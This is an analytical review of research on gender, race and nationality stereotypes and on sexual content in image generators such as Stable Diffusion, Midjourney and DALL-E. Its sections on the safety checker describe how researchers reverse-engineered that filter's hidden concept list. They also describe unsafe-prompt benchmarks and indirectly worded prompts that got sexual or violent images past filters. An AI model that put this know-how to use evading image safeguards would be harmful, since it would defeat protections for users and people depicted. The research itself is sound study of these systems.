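| Occupations | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Adjectives | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The scores within each row differ by at most 0.07. When two of the researchers checked 90 sets of pictures, they disagreed with GPT-4o on about 12% of its answers, so these scores cannot establish a ranking. The scores also do not measure how strong a stereotype is, because a picture of a nurse gets the same point for gender whether women make up 60% or 100% of the nurses the system draws.

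Klassert and colleagues counted the men and women in pictures made by five models. They used 453 English and 604 German prompts about 151 occupations, and each model made four pictures per prompt, for a total of 21,140. They labelled the faces with FairFace, one of the more accurate classifiers in earlier tests. Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium both produced men in more than 55% of cases, in English and in German. DALL-E 3 produced about as many women as men.

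The researchers also ran a website where people compared pictures from two unnamed models and chose the less biased set. They converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A higher rating means that people chose a model as less biased more often. The table shows these ratings for English prompts.

| Model | White faces, English prompts | White faces, German prompts | Human rating on bias |
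|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 46% | 1050 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% | 1033 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 70% | 81% | 1061 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% | 954 |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% | 902 |

The human ratings match the counts at the bottom of the table but not at the top, where Midjourney is narrowly ahead of DALL-E 3. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

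P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Midjourney's 11-point lead implies it would win about 52% of its comparisons with DALL-E 3. People made only 251 English comparisons, or about 25 for each pair of models, so the two are effectively tied. Voters also saw at most four pictures per model at a time. Four pictures of accountants, for example, are too few to tell that a model draws white people in 70% of its pictures. The ratings therefore reflect what users notice rather than a model's overall skew. They also differed from automatic measures of picture quality. DALL-E 3 came first on a standard score for resemblance to real photographs but last with the voters.

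Klassert and colleagues compared the share of women with German employment statistics and found no general amplification. In technical jobs, every model except Playground drew a larger share of women than the workforce has. The prompts may explain this, because a quarter of the German ones used the feminine form of the job title, which specifies a woman. In the pictures from German prompts, women made up 34% of the people in technical jobs. If that figure includes the feminine prompts and they produced only women, then women made up only about 12% of the people produced by the remaining prompts.

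On this evidence, Midjourney 6.1 was about as skewed as the Stable Diffusion models of its time. DALL-E 3 is harder to rank. It was clearly the most varied in Klassert and colleagues' counts but no better than the others on the stereotype index, where it scored lowest of the three for occupations and highest for nationalities. These index differences are small, but OpenAI's hidden rewriting of prompts could produce this pattern.

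### What an outsider cannot hold still

A company can change a closed service between two tests without telling anyone. Ferreira had this problem with ChatGPT. In a pilot study, he had version 3.5 write short scenes about pastors and decide who the pastors were. Five of the ten pastors in the unhappy scenes were Black, while none in the happy scenes were. When he repeated the test with ChatGPT-4o, each set had two Black pastors, and he dropped that part of the study. Midjourney numbers its versions, so a tester can name the model, but not every change to the filters or software around it. Rest of World stored all its pictures on GitHub, according to the Online Journalism Awards' page on the project, so other people can check its count of sombreros even if Midjourney no longer produces similar images.

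Services may also use information that the tester never typed. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, noticed that Meta's Emu model used information about the user when it made pictures through WhatsApp, so two people could enter the same prompt and get different results without knowing why.

Refusals also distort the sample. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) found that DALL-E 3 blocked 72% of their politics prompts about China but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. An audit of only the finished images would miss that difference. The researchers had also planned to study the image service of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but around March 2026, before they could start, xAI stopped showing how it rewrote prompts.

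Midjourney did not answer Rest of World's questions about its training data, so the explanations in the article are guesses. One researcher suggested that the 94 American women reflected the many actresses, models and bloggers in American media. Another suggested that women in some cultures are less willing to have their pictures online.

### Corrections to DALL-E and Gemini

Fraser and colleagues describe two ways for a system to handle a prompt that doesn't specify a person's appearance. It can keep the picture ambiguous, for instance by showing the person from behind, or it can vary the people across pictures. OpenAI took the second approach with DALL-E 2 in 2022.

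According to Rest of World, OpenAI introduced some of DALL-E 2's bias towards men when it filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data. The filter removed more pictures of women than of men, probably because more of the pictures of women were sexualised, and the model then generated more men. OpenAI reweighted the remaining pictures to restore the balance, and it also made the system vary the people it showed for prompts such as "a portrait of a teacher".

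The results for DALL-E 2 were mixed. Fraser and colleagues saw fewer extreme differences in skin colour in its images than in those of the other two systems, but it still drew mostly men, and its "poor" people were still mostly dark-skinned men. Luccioni and colleagues found that its pictures of occupations were more skewed than Stable Diffusion's. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's measures had not stopped the stereotypes. Ferreira recounts one of their examples. When they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, DALL-E 2 drew a woman in a wheelchair watching somebody else lead it, but when they asked for a blonde woman leading a meeting, it drew her leading it.

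For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Urman and colleagues give an example in which "a family" became a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children, each of a different ethnicity. Prompt revision would explain the even gender balance and the high share of non-white faces that Klassert and colleagues found. Hammad and Sowah found that DALL-E 3 favoured women, and in one set of pictures every data scientist was a woman. They suspect prompt revision, which may overcorrect.

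Longer prompts seem to remove the variety in gender and race from DALL-E 3's pictures. Ferreira had ChatGPT-4o write scenes of three to five sentences about judges, pastors, poets and rappers, then illustrate them with DALL-E 3, 20 pictures for each occupation. All the judges and pastors were white men. So were most of the poets, and all the rappers were men. Women and non-white people appeared mainly as onlookers. Ferreira labelled the pictures alone, and he requested them in batches of ten within a chat, which he says makes them more uniform. Even so, 40 white men out of 40 is much less varied than what DALL-E 3 produced for short prompts. When he asked for ten pastors with a specified mix of genders and races, he got 21 people, only three of them women.

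Ferreira objects to assigning gender and race at random, not only to the cases where it fails. A generic setting such as "a technology conference" has no correct mix of people, because a conference in Nairobi looks different from one in Silicon Valley. In his view, a service that picks these traits at random has given up on representing anyone. This is a fair complaint from a user who wants realism, but the service has to depict someone, and a random mix at least avoids always defaulting to a white man.

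Google's Gemini had the opposite problem from Midjourney. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after it had produced historically false ones. FlowingData's *National identity stereotypes through generative AI* (2024) compared this "forced diversity" with the sameness that Rest of World had found. The prompt "an Indian person" doesn't specify age or gender, but Midjourney depicted the same ones almost every time. A prompt about a historical event may leave little room for variation, so a service that varies the people anyway will get the facts wrong. A good correction has to distinguish between these cases, and aiming for equal shares or matching workforce statistics doesn't do that.

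### How rewriting adds stereotypes

When a service rewrites a user's prompt, it can introduce stereotypes as well as remove them. Urman and colleagues tested this on three services that returned their rewritten prompts: DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and submitted each one in English without naming a country. They then submitted each prompt with a country added, translated into a language spoken there, for 31 combinations of language and place. In total, they submitted 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

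Their first measure is how much the rewritten text changes when the prompt names a place. A program turns both rewritten texts into vectors, and the score is

CMS = 1 − cos(text without a place, text with a place)

The United States had the lowest score in all three services, from 0.21 to 0.31, which means that the pictures for "a living room" and "a living room in the United States" were more alike than those for any other pair. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47. Translation could account for part of this gap, but the Australian and Indian prompts in English also scored higher than the American ones. Basu and colleagues had found a similar American default in pictures from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2.

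A high score can be appropriate, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. So the researchers also checked whether the services added the same few words whatever the subject. They averaged the share of a place's added vocabulary that was distinctive of that place and the share of prompts that received at least one of its ten most distinctive words. Switzerland and Finland had the worst results. At least one of each country's ten words, which included "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts, including prompts about politics and advertising. The services added a street of snow-dusted buildings to a prompt about a Finnish lawyer, and the Sydney Opera House and a koala to one about an Australian opposition politician. For Mexico, the distinctive words included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus".

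An image model might draw the koala anyway, so none of this proves that the rewriting changes the pictures. To test whether it does, Urman and colleagues took prompts that GPT-Image had rewritten and gave both versions to SDXL Lightning (a variant of Stable Diffusion XL) and Flux-2-Dev, two open models that don't rewrite prompts. They kept all other settings the same, so any consistent difference had to come from the text. Another model then described each picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

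Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of the United Kingdom, only with the revised prompts. The score for narrow vocabulary rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux-2-Dev. India was a partial exception, because the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

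This is good evidence that rewriting prompts causes some of the stereotyping, but not that it causes most of it. The image models had high scores even without rewriting, and across the three commercial services, only 33% to 46% of the distinctive things in the pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The experiment covered only four English-speaking countries, plus a smaller test on Switzerland, and used one rewriting model, GPT-5.4 nano, which the researchers chose partly because it was cheap. They did not test Midjourney's service. They did test SDXL Lightning, which shows how Stable Diffusion responds to a rewritten prompt. That result matters for apps that rewrite prompts, but not for someone who types directly into a private copy.

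Rewriting prompts can reduce stereotypes if the rewriter is told to avoid them. Barve and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their 100 prompts this way, and the average stereotype index fell from 0.36 to 0.14 for nationalities and from 0.35 to 0.11 for occupations. GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and scored the results, so the true improvement may be smaller. The dietitians were still all women. The pictures of Bangladeshis now showed offices and city streets instead of markets and villages, and the researchers worried that the pictures had lost what was specific to Bangladesh.

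### The default person in 2026

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026. He used four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, added "photorealistic" to each, and generated 400 images with each model for each prompt, 3,200 in all.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
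|---|---|---|
| A human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| An individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| A person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Balestri used DeepFace, the classifier that mislabelled many women as men in pictures from Stable Diffusion. That error cannot explain the high share of women in Gemini's pictures, because it lowers the count of women. It could affect the results for GPT Image 1.5. If DeepFace missed women in that model's pictures as often as in those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, close to half of the people drawn for "a person" would be women, but the correction would change almost nothing for "a human being". However, DeepFace labelled 99% of Gemini's pictures of "a person" as women, so it evidently recognises women well in at least some modern pictures.

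DeepFace classified more than 96% of the people as white. It identified no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and 6 Asian people in GPT Image 1.5's. Gemini's pictures look somewhat less uniform in Balestri's separate measurement of skin colour. Most of Gemini's pictures of "a person" fell in the third or fourth of the six skin types, while about 90% of GPT Image 1.5's people fell in the two lightest types.

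DALL-E 3 drew white people in only 43% of its pictures for English prompts about occupations. OpenAI's later model may therefore depict a less varied range of people, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and classifiers. Balestri suggests that Gemini's bias towards women could be an overcorrection of the older bias towards men, which only Google could confirm. OpenAI has since released Images 2.5 and 2.6, and his figures may not hold for them.

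## Prompting experiments on sexual content

Researchers have tested for sexual pictures in two situations. In the first, the user asks for a sexual picture, or words a prompt so that one is likely, and the test measures how often the system complies. In the second, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a portrait, and gets a sexual picture anyway. People disagree about whether a system should comply in the first situation, but hardly anyone would defend the result in the second.

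Most of these experiments produce too many pictures for people to inspect, so researchers use software to count the explicit ones. They often use Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, so its mistakes carry over into their results.

### How the safety checker decides

The developers published the checker's code without documenting it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how the checker operates from the code for version 1.4. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector, and the checker computes its cosine similarity to 17 stored vectors, each made from a word or phrase for an unsafe concept. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept, the checker turns the picture black. Three more stored vectors represent depictions of children. If a picture comes close to any of these, the checker lowers all 17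 thresholds and so blocks more readily.

To find the words behind the 17 vectors, Rando and colleagues ran a long list of candidates through CLIP's text encoder and compared the results with the vectors. They recovered 15 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 refer to nudity or sex, so the checker ignores violence and gore. The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language, but the model's documentation gives a different reason. *DiffGuard* (2024) still listed the missing documentation as a weakness. People who try to evade filters of this kind can often do so.

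The checker also blocks harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blacked out 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name in the prompt with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "NSFW" (not safe for work), and the checker relies only on CLIP to identify what a picture shows.

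*Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) gives a blocking rate for a much wider range of subjects. The prompts were single terms, such as "coucal" (a bird) and "soccer ball". The checker blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76%, which implies a total of about 262,000. Some were false alarms, including pictures for "system clock", so the 1.76% combines requested sexual content, unrequested sexual content and false alarms. The checker also let through sexual pictures for a vulgar term.

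The checker passed more than 98% of the pictures made from single terms. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which safety filters and nudity detectors wrongly blocked up to 99% of harmless pictures, but such a high rate may come from a difficult set of test pictures.

In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project that invited people to search for harmful outputs, the checker flagged 40% of the pictures that people had marked unsafe. Some of those pictures were violent or showed stereotypes, which the checker was not built to detect, so the 40% understates how well it recognises sexual content.

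### Sexual pictures nobody asked for

Ghosh and Caliskan came across sexual content by accident. They were using Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make front-facing photos of people from different countries when it began returning black squares in place of some of the women. For Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, the safety checker blacked out 17 of 150 pictures of women, or 11% (with a margin of error from about 7% to 17%).

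The researchers then ran the pictures through a separate NSFW detector, which scores each picture from 0 to 1 in five categories. The "sexy" category is meant for sexual pictures that fall short of pornography. The average "sexy" score was 0.04 for "a man", 0.06 for "a person", 0.10 for "a person of nonbinary gender" and 0.26 for "a woman". The average for women from Latin America was 0.63.

| Country in the prompt for a woman | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score | "Sexy" minus "neutral" |
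|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 | +0.48 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 | +0.22 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 | +0.12 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 | +0.04 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 | −0.38 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 | −0.37 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 | −0.36 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 | −0.48 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 | −0.73 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 | −0.77 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 | −0.77 |

The paper's text gives a score of 0.11 for women from the UK and its table gives 0.16, but this makes little difference to the comparison. The scores are not shares of pictures, and they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive categories because the two scores for Colombia add up to 1.24.

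Ghosh and Caliskan treat a picture as NSFW when its "sexy" score is higher than its "neutral" score. By that rule, only the averages for women from Venezuela, Colombia, Peru and Mexico count as NSFW. The researchers also describe Indian and Egyptian women as sexualised, but the average "sexy" score for Indian women is only slightly above that for American women, and the Egyptian average is below it. Ethiopian and Japanese women have the lowest "sexy" scores. The results therefore support a claim about Latin American women, a narrower group than the "women of color" in the paper's title.

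A biased detector could have produced some of this pattern. Ghosh and Caliskan reply that earlier research found their detector more likely to miss sexual pictures than to wrongly flag other pictures. But a detector can miss many sexual pictures overall and still rate one group's pictures too high. Their own inspection of the pictures is better evidence. Although the prompt asked for the same front-facing photo in every case, most pictures of American and European women were headshots, while those of Latin American women showed more of the body and accentuated the breasts and hips.

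In the earlier research, Wolfe and colleagues (2023) looked for sexual objectification, which means treating a person as a body rather than as someone with thoughts and feelings. They examined nine CLIP models trained on material from the web and found evidence of this bias, according to *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024). Ghosh and Caliskan add that the people in the test pictures were all light-skinned and that sexualisation affected women more than men.

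Stable Diffusion uses models of this kind both to process prompts and to check pictures. If such a model links women with sexual content, it could make the generated pictures more sexual, and it could also make the checker flag innocent pictures of women. The black squares alone are not enough to distinguish these effects. However, in the test by Rando and colleagues, the checker passed every picture of a woman in a swimsuit, so little clothing alone was not enough to trigger it.

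Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied beauty standards in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, using 5,984 pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model whose makers say they trained it only on safe-for-work pictures. The prompts described people's looks, for example "a man with grey hair", and asked for a full-length realistic photo. Half of the pictures came from longer descriptions that a language model wrote from the same phrases. Sixty social media users in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three people rating each one.

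The abstract's claim that 22% of the pictures "contained explicit content" overstates the result. Participants rated how sexual each picture was from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work), and 22% of the *ratings* were 4 or higher. A picture might get a 4 for showing a tight dress. The lowest rating, 1, made up 56% of the total. Participants agreed only moderately (0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), as expected for a judgement that depends on taste and experience.

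These prompts did not ask for nudity, but both models produced it, and the paper shows censored examples. The study found no significant difference between version 3.5 and the other model, which was trained on supposedly safe pictures. The rate for ordinary portraits is probably lower, because a full-length photo shows more of the body than a headshot and many of the prompts drew attention to physical features.

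Dinkar and colleagues also conclude that unflattering descriptions led to more sexualised pictures, but the pattern in their results is less simple. The largest difference they list, 0.62 points on the six-point scale, is between flattering prompts for men and neutral prompts for women.

### Prompts likely to produce sexual pictures

Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) is a standard collection for testing how image generators respond to prompts that invite unsafe content. Schramowski and colleagues published it in 2023 along with Safe Latent Diffusion, a method for steering Stable Diffusion away from such content during image generation. They took the prompts from Lexica, a website where people share prompts and pictures. The collection has about 4,700 prompts, of which 931 concern nudity.

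A typical test, such as the one in *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), generates three images per prompt and runs them through two programs: NudeNet, which checks for sexual content, and Q16, which checks for a wider range of unsafe material. *DiffGuard* points out that NudeNet detects only nudity, so it misses clothed people in sexual poses.

Many I2P prompts do not plainly request a sexual picture. Wu and colleagues found that the prompts in their sample were mostly art-related, with an implied sexual meaning. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 sometimes produced nude women when a prompt asked for a particular artist's style. One prompt specified clothes, but 1.5 left them out and 2.1 drew clothes that did not cover the body. A model can therefore score high on I2P because it produces sexual images that users requested, nudity they did not want, or both.

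Wu and colleagues ran a larger comparison of versions with 1,334 prompts: 200 from I2P, 500 from the message board 4chan, 404 from Lexica, 200 from DiffusionDB (a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users) and 30 made from templates. They generated 40,020 pictures, ten per prompt with each of three versions, and used the safety checker to count the unsafe ones. The average unsafe share fell from 20.9% in version 1.5 to 14.4% in 2.1 and 11.3% in XL. It was 11.7% for Stable Cascade, a model that Stability AI released in February 2024.

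These averages probably count each of the five prompt collections equally, so they don't give the share of all pictures that the checker flagged. The published average for Stable Cascade matches the results only if the 30 template prompts weigh as much as the 500 from 4chan. If the other averages were calculated the same way, they still allow a comparison between versions, but they depend heavily on the choice of collections.

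The choice of prompts also put version 1.5 at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues took only prompts from I2P and DiffusionDB whose existing pictures had an NSFW label. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had made the DiffusionDB pictures, so those prompts had already produced flagged content in models closely related to 1.5. A new model that was just as likely to make sexual pictures, but from different prompts, would have scored lower on this set.

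Still, selection probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Two of the researchers looked through the pictures and saw nudity and sexual behaviour gradually disappear, while the pictures for other kinds of unsafe prompt stayed about as bad. *PromptSafe* (2025) used a different classifier on pictures generated from sexual prompts in I2P, and found that the unsafe share fell from 72.64% for version 1.4 to 48.76% for 2.1. The percentages in its comparison all fit a set of 201 pictures, which would give a margin of error of about seven points, much smaller than the drop.

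Although XL scored lower, it tended to ignore part of the request when the prompt was explicit. Wu and colleagues examined 21 explicit prompts for which XL had produced safe pictures. Only two of the results plausibly matched what the user had written, and the other 19 matched it only in part. For 29 prompts with an implied sexual meaning, all of XL's pictures were safe and plausible, and it usually found an acceptable way to carry out the art prompts too.

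### When the filter also does the measuring

Researchers cannot use the safety checker to judge how well it filters, because it would find no sexual pictures among those it had already let through. To find the ones it missed, they need people or a different program to look at the pictures.

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the checker only to measure. Its mistakes still affect their results. If r is the true share of sexual pictures, s the share of those that the checker flags and f the share of harmless pictures that it flags by mistake, the measured share is

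m = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Checker errors distort the results more in studies of unrequested sexual content, where the true rate is low. Suppose the checker catches 90% of sexual pictures and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If half the pictures are sexual, it flags 46% of all pictures, close to the true rate. If only 1% are sexual, it flags 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged pictures are not sexual.

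Wu and colleagues tested the checker against human labels. Two of them labelled 2,250 pictures and discarded those on which they disagreed, leaving 295 unsafe pictures and 1,697 safe ones. The checker matched 80.22% of these labels, and a second classifier, designed to recognise several kinds of unsafe picture, matched 74.30%. Wu and colleagues chose the checker because it was more accurate, but labelling every picture safe would have matched 85%.

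The published numbers imply that the checker missed most of the unsafe pictures. It flagged about 255 of the 2,250 pictures. Even if all of those were among the pictures the researchers kept, an accuracy of 80.22% means it caught at most 78 of the 295 unsafe ones. More than half of the pictures it flagged in that set were ones both researchers considered safe.

The definition of "unsafe" explains some of the misses, because it included violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures, which the checker ignores. It does not explain the false alarms, which may have occurred because the researchers accepted nudity in paintings that the checker blocked. The 0.209 for version 1.5 is the share of pictures that the checker flags, and people might flag a quite different share.

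The direction of change between versions is more reliable than the size.

| Measurement | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker, all 1,334 prompts | 0.209 | 0.144 | 0.113 |
| Safety checker, sample of 75 prompts | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.065 |
| Second classifier, same 75 prompts | 0.163 | 0.124 | 0.101 |

On the same pictures, the unsafe share fell by 63% according to the checker and by 38% according to the second classifier. A decline in sexual content but not in violence would explain the difference, since only the second classifier is designed to detect violence.

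Another possible reason for the larger drop is that the checker exaggerates the improvement. The checker relies on CLIP, as does the LAION detector that Stability AI used to filter the training pictures for version 2. Sexual pictures that CLIP fails to recognise could have passed through that filter into the training data, and the checker could then miss similar pictures in the output. Wu and colleagues argue that the checker is objective because it played no part in training the models, but that does not rule out this shared error.

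The checker flagged 11% of the pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru that Ghosh and Caliskan made with version 2.1. With the same version, it flagged an average of 14% across prompts that Wu and colleagues had chosen as likely to produce unsafe pictures. By this rough comparison, a plain request for a photo of a woman from one of these countries was almost as likely to trigger the checker as the average prompt in Wu's set. Some of the 11% could be false alarms, but the separate detector and the researchers' own inspection support the result.

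### Versions 3 and 3.5

Tests of newer versions have mostly used prompts that openly ask for unsafe images. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face and the five most downloaded on Civitai. Of the 40 prompts that did not name a public figure, 30 asked for nudity or sex and 10 for violence. The researchers generated 20 images per prompt with each model and used a commercial moderation service to classify them.

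Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was the safest of the ten models, with 55.13% of its pictures judged safe. Epic Realism, a fine-tuned variant, was the least safe, at 18.38%. The average was 35.5%. Models from Civitai were generally less safe than those from Hugging Face.

Schneider and Hagendorff stress that no model refused a request, but this is expected, because a diffusion model on its own always returns a picture, even if it fails to draw what the prompt describes. A refusal has to come from a separate filter. How often the requested content appeared is more relevant, and it depended strongly on gender. Across the ten models, 69.4% of the pictures for prompts about nude women were unsafe, compared with 30.6% for nude men. More than half of the pictures of men cut the body off at the waist, while only 18.4% of those of women hid or left out the genitals. The researchers suspect that the training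 pictures contained many more nude women than nude men.

DeepFace most often labeled the people in the nude and sexual pictures as white (41.1%) and seldom as Black (7.9%). Its race labels are unreliable, so these figures are approximate. They also can't be compared directly with the results for Latin American women, because these prompts did not name a country or race.

Two years later, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos tested five open models, including Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, with external filters switched off (*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, 2026). People judged 1,500 of the resulting pictures. They considered 47.6% of the pictures from prompts meant to produce sexual content harmful, compared with 89.2% for prompts about gore.

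The 47.6% figure covers all five models, two of which were community variants of the official releases. Automatic moderation software flagged about 10% to 11% of the pictures from the official models as sexual, compared with 32.6% and 45.8% from the two variants. The true rates are probably higher, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that such software was usually right when it flagged a picture but missed many harmful ones. Given the gap between the official models and the variants, tests of an official release may reveal little about what people generate with altered copies.

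The two studies show that the official models could still produce sexual pictures when a prompt called for them. Because the studies used different prompts, filters and definitions of harm, comparing their percentages does not establish whether version 3.5 is safer than XL or 3 Medium.

### Midjourney and indirectly worded prompts

Because Midjourney filters prompts, a test with openly sexual requests would mostly measure refusals. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, instead used prompts with no openly unsafe words. They searched Lexica for four kinds of unsafe content (violent, pornographic, disturbing and hateful) and removed every prompt that contained a word from a list of explicit terms. More than 2,000 prompts remained, and each of six systems made four pictures per prompt.

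The researchers counted a picture as NSFW if either the safety checker or the second classifier from the test by Wu and colleagues flagged it. That classifier also sorted pictures by type.

| System | Flagged by the safety checker | Pornographic | Violent | Disturbing | NSFW overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 14.49% | 9.02% | 14.64% | 6.89% | 33.38% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8.36% | 6.75% | 15.27% | 6.48% | 30.05% |
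| Stable Diffusion XL | 7.92% | 5.35% | 17.29% | 3.97% | 30.53% |
| Midjourney | 6.25% | 1.72% | 18.53% | 7.95% | 27.37% |
| DALL-E 2 | 6.54% | 1.49% | 4.75% | 2.37% | 13.27% |
| DALL-E 3 | 4.90% | 0.75% | 9.24% | 2.64% | 17.75% |

Violent pictures account for about two-thirds of Midjourney's 27.37%, so that figure should not be read as a rate of sexual pictures. The classifier labelled 18.53% of Midjourney's pictures violent and only 1.72% pornographic. The safety checker, which looks only for sexual content, flagged 6.25%. Together, the two programs flagged at most about 8% as sexual, and the true share is probably lower because both make false alarms. Midjourney produced a smaller share of pornographic pictures than any version of Stable Diffusion in the test, but the largest share of violent ones.

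The share of pornographic images fell from 9.02% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 5.35% in XL, but the share of violent images rose from 14.64% to 17.29%, so the overall NSFW rate hardly changed. Comparisons of NSFW rates between studies therefore depend on whether each rate includes violence.

None of these percentages describes ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues searched specifically for prompts associated with unsafe pictures. The Midjourney figures also depend on the model and filters of the time. They are reasonable evidence that indirect wording could still produce some sexual pictures on Midjourney in 2024, but poor evidence of how often it does so with V8.2.

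## What records of real use show

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the prompts. To learn what people make on their own, other researchers have collected pictures and prompts from public chat channels, social media and websites where users share models. None of these collections is a random sample of all use. They miss people who generate pictures on their own computers and keep them private, and in some places a filter or a moderator had already removed sexual pictures. The measured share of NSFW pictures ranges from about 1% to 80%, depending largely on where the researchers looked.

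### Stable Diffusion's public channels

*DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 14 million pictures and 1.8 million distinct prompts from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, where early users could have a bot run version 1 of the model on their prompts before its public release. It covers only 12 days in August 2022, as Zheng, Simsar and colleagues point out in *Stylebreeder* (2024). Most of these users were probably enthusiasts who already knew other image generators. Xie and colleagues counted 10,380 users, one of whom submitted 19,556 prompts, almost 1% of the total.

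The server's rules prohibited sexual and violent pictures. Moderators removed some, and a built-in filter blurred pictures it classified as unsafe, but some explicit ones got through. Wang and colleagues ran a classifier over every picture so that other researchers could exclude the explicit ones. They describe the share it flagged only as "small", but it can be calculated from their test of the classifier.

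For the test, they labelled about 5,000 pictures by hand, half of which the classifier had flagged. Only 31.5% of the flagged pictures were really NSFW. The classifier caught 97.22% of the NSFW pictures in this sample, but flagged pictures were far more common in the sample than in the whole collection. After correcting for this, Wang and colleagues estimated that it caught only 30.37%. The correction multiplies the missed pictures by the ratio of unflagged to flagged pictures in the collection, so that ratio must be

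k = (1/0.3037 − 1) / (1/0.9722 − 1) ≈ 80

The classifier therefore flagged about one picture in 81, or 1.2%. The share that a person would label NSFW is

1.2% × 0.315 / 0.3037 ≈ 1.3%

These two figures are close only because the classifier's mistakes nearly cancel out. Most of the pictures it flagged were harmless, and it missed most of the NSFW ones. The estimate also depends on only about 22 missed pictures in the hand-labelled sample, so the true share could be from about 0.9% to 1.7%.

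By the same calculation, 8.3% of the prompts were flagged and about 4.5% were really NSFW. That is higher than for the pictures, partly because the prompt classifier looked for toxic language as well as sexual content. The filter may also have blurred many of the pictures that sexual prompts produced. The 1.3% is best read as what remained visible on a server that banned such pictures, and it is a poor guide to how often people wanted them.

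Many prompts also named real people. More than 65,000 pictures came from prompts that named Donald Trump, and more than 48,000 from prompts that named Joe Biden. Users often named female celebrities too, sometimes in a sexual context. Wang and colleagues say these cases could amount to non-consensual pornography, but they don't count them.

Some of the stereotyping in real use comes from what users request. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024), an analysis of all 1.8 million prompts in DiffusionDB, concludes that users wanted stereotypical depictions of men and women. The audits with bare prompts exclude users' stereotypes by design, but a picture made in real use can combine them with the model's.

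### Twitter and Midjourney's Discord

In *TWIGMA*, Chen and Zou (2023) collected 805,650 pictures that people posted on Twitter between January 2021 and March 2023 under any of 19 hashtags, such as #aiart and #midjourney. The collection includes pictures from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, DALL-E and other systems. Some of the pictures aren't AI-made, because people also posted screenshots and real photographs under the same hashtags.

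Chen and Zou had a program sort the pictures into ten groups by similarity. Two of the groups contained large amounts of sexual material, mostly of women. The overall share of sexual pictures can't be worked out from this, because the groups differ in size and contain other pictures too, and Chen and Zou do not give a figure. They also found that the Twitter pictures largely overlapped with those in DiffusionDB, except for one dense cluster that was missing from DiffusionDB. The pictures in that cluster were often sexual and in styles such as anime. This is good evidence that the rules on the Stable Diffusion server kept out a kind of picture that people were making elsewhere.

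Posting habits distort this collection in both directions. Among the pictures that least resembled human-made images, many of the most-liked were anime-style sexual ones, which gave people a reason to post more of them. But Chen and Zou could not download about 10% of the pictures because the tweets had been deleted or removed. If sexual pictures were more likely to disappear, the collection understates how many of them people posted. People worried about their reputation would also have posted fewer than they made.

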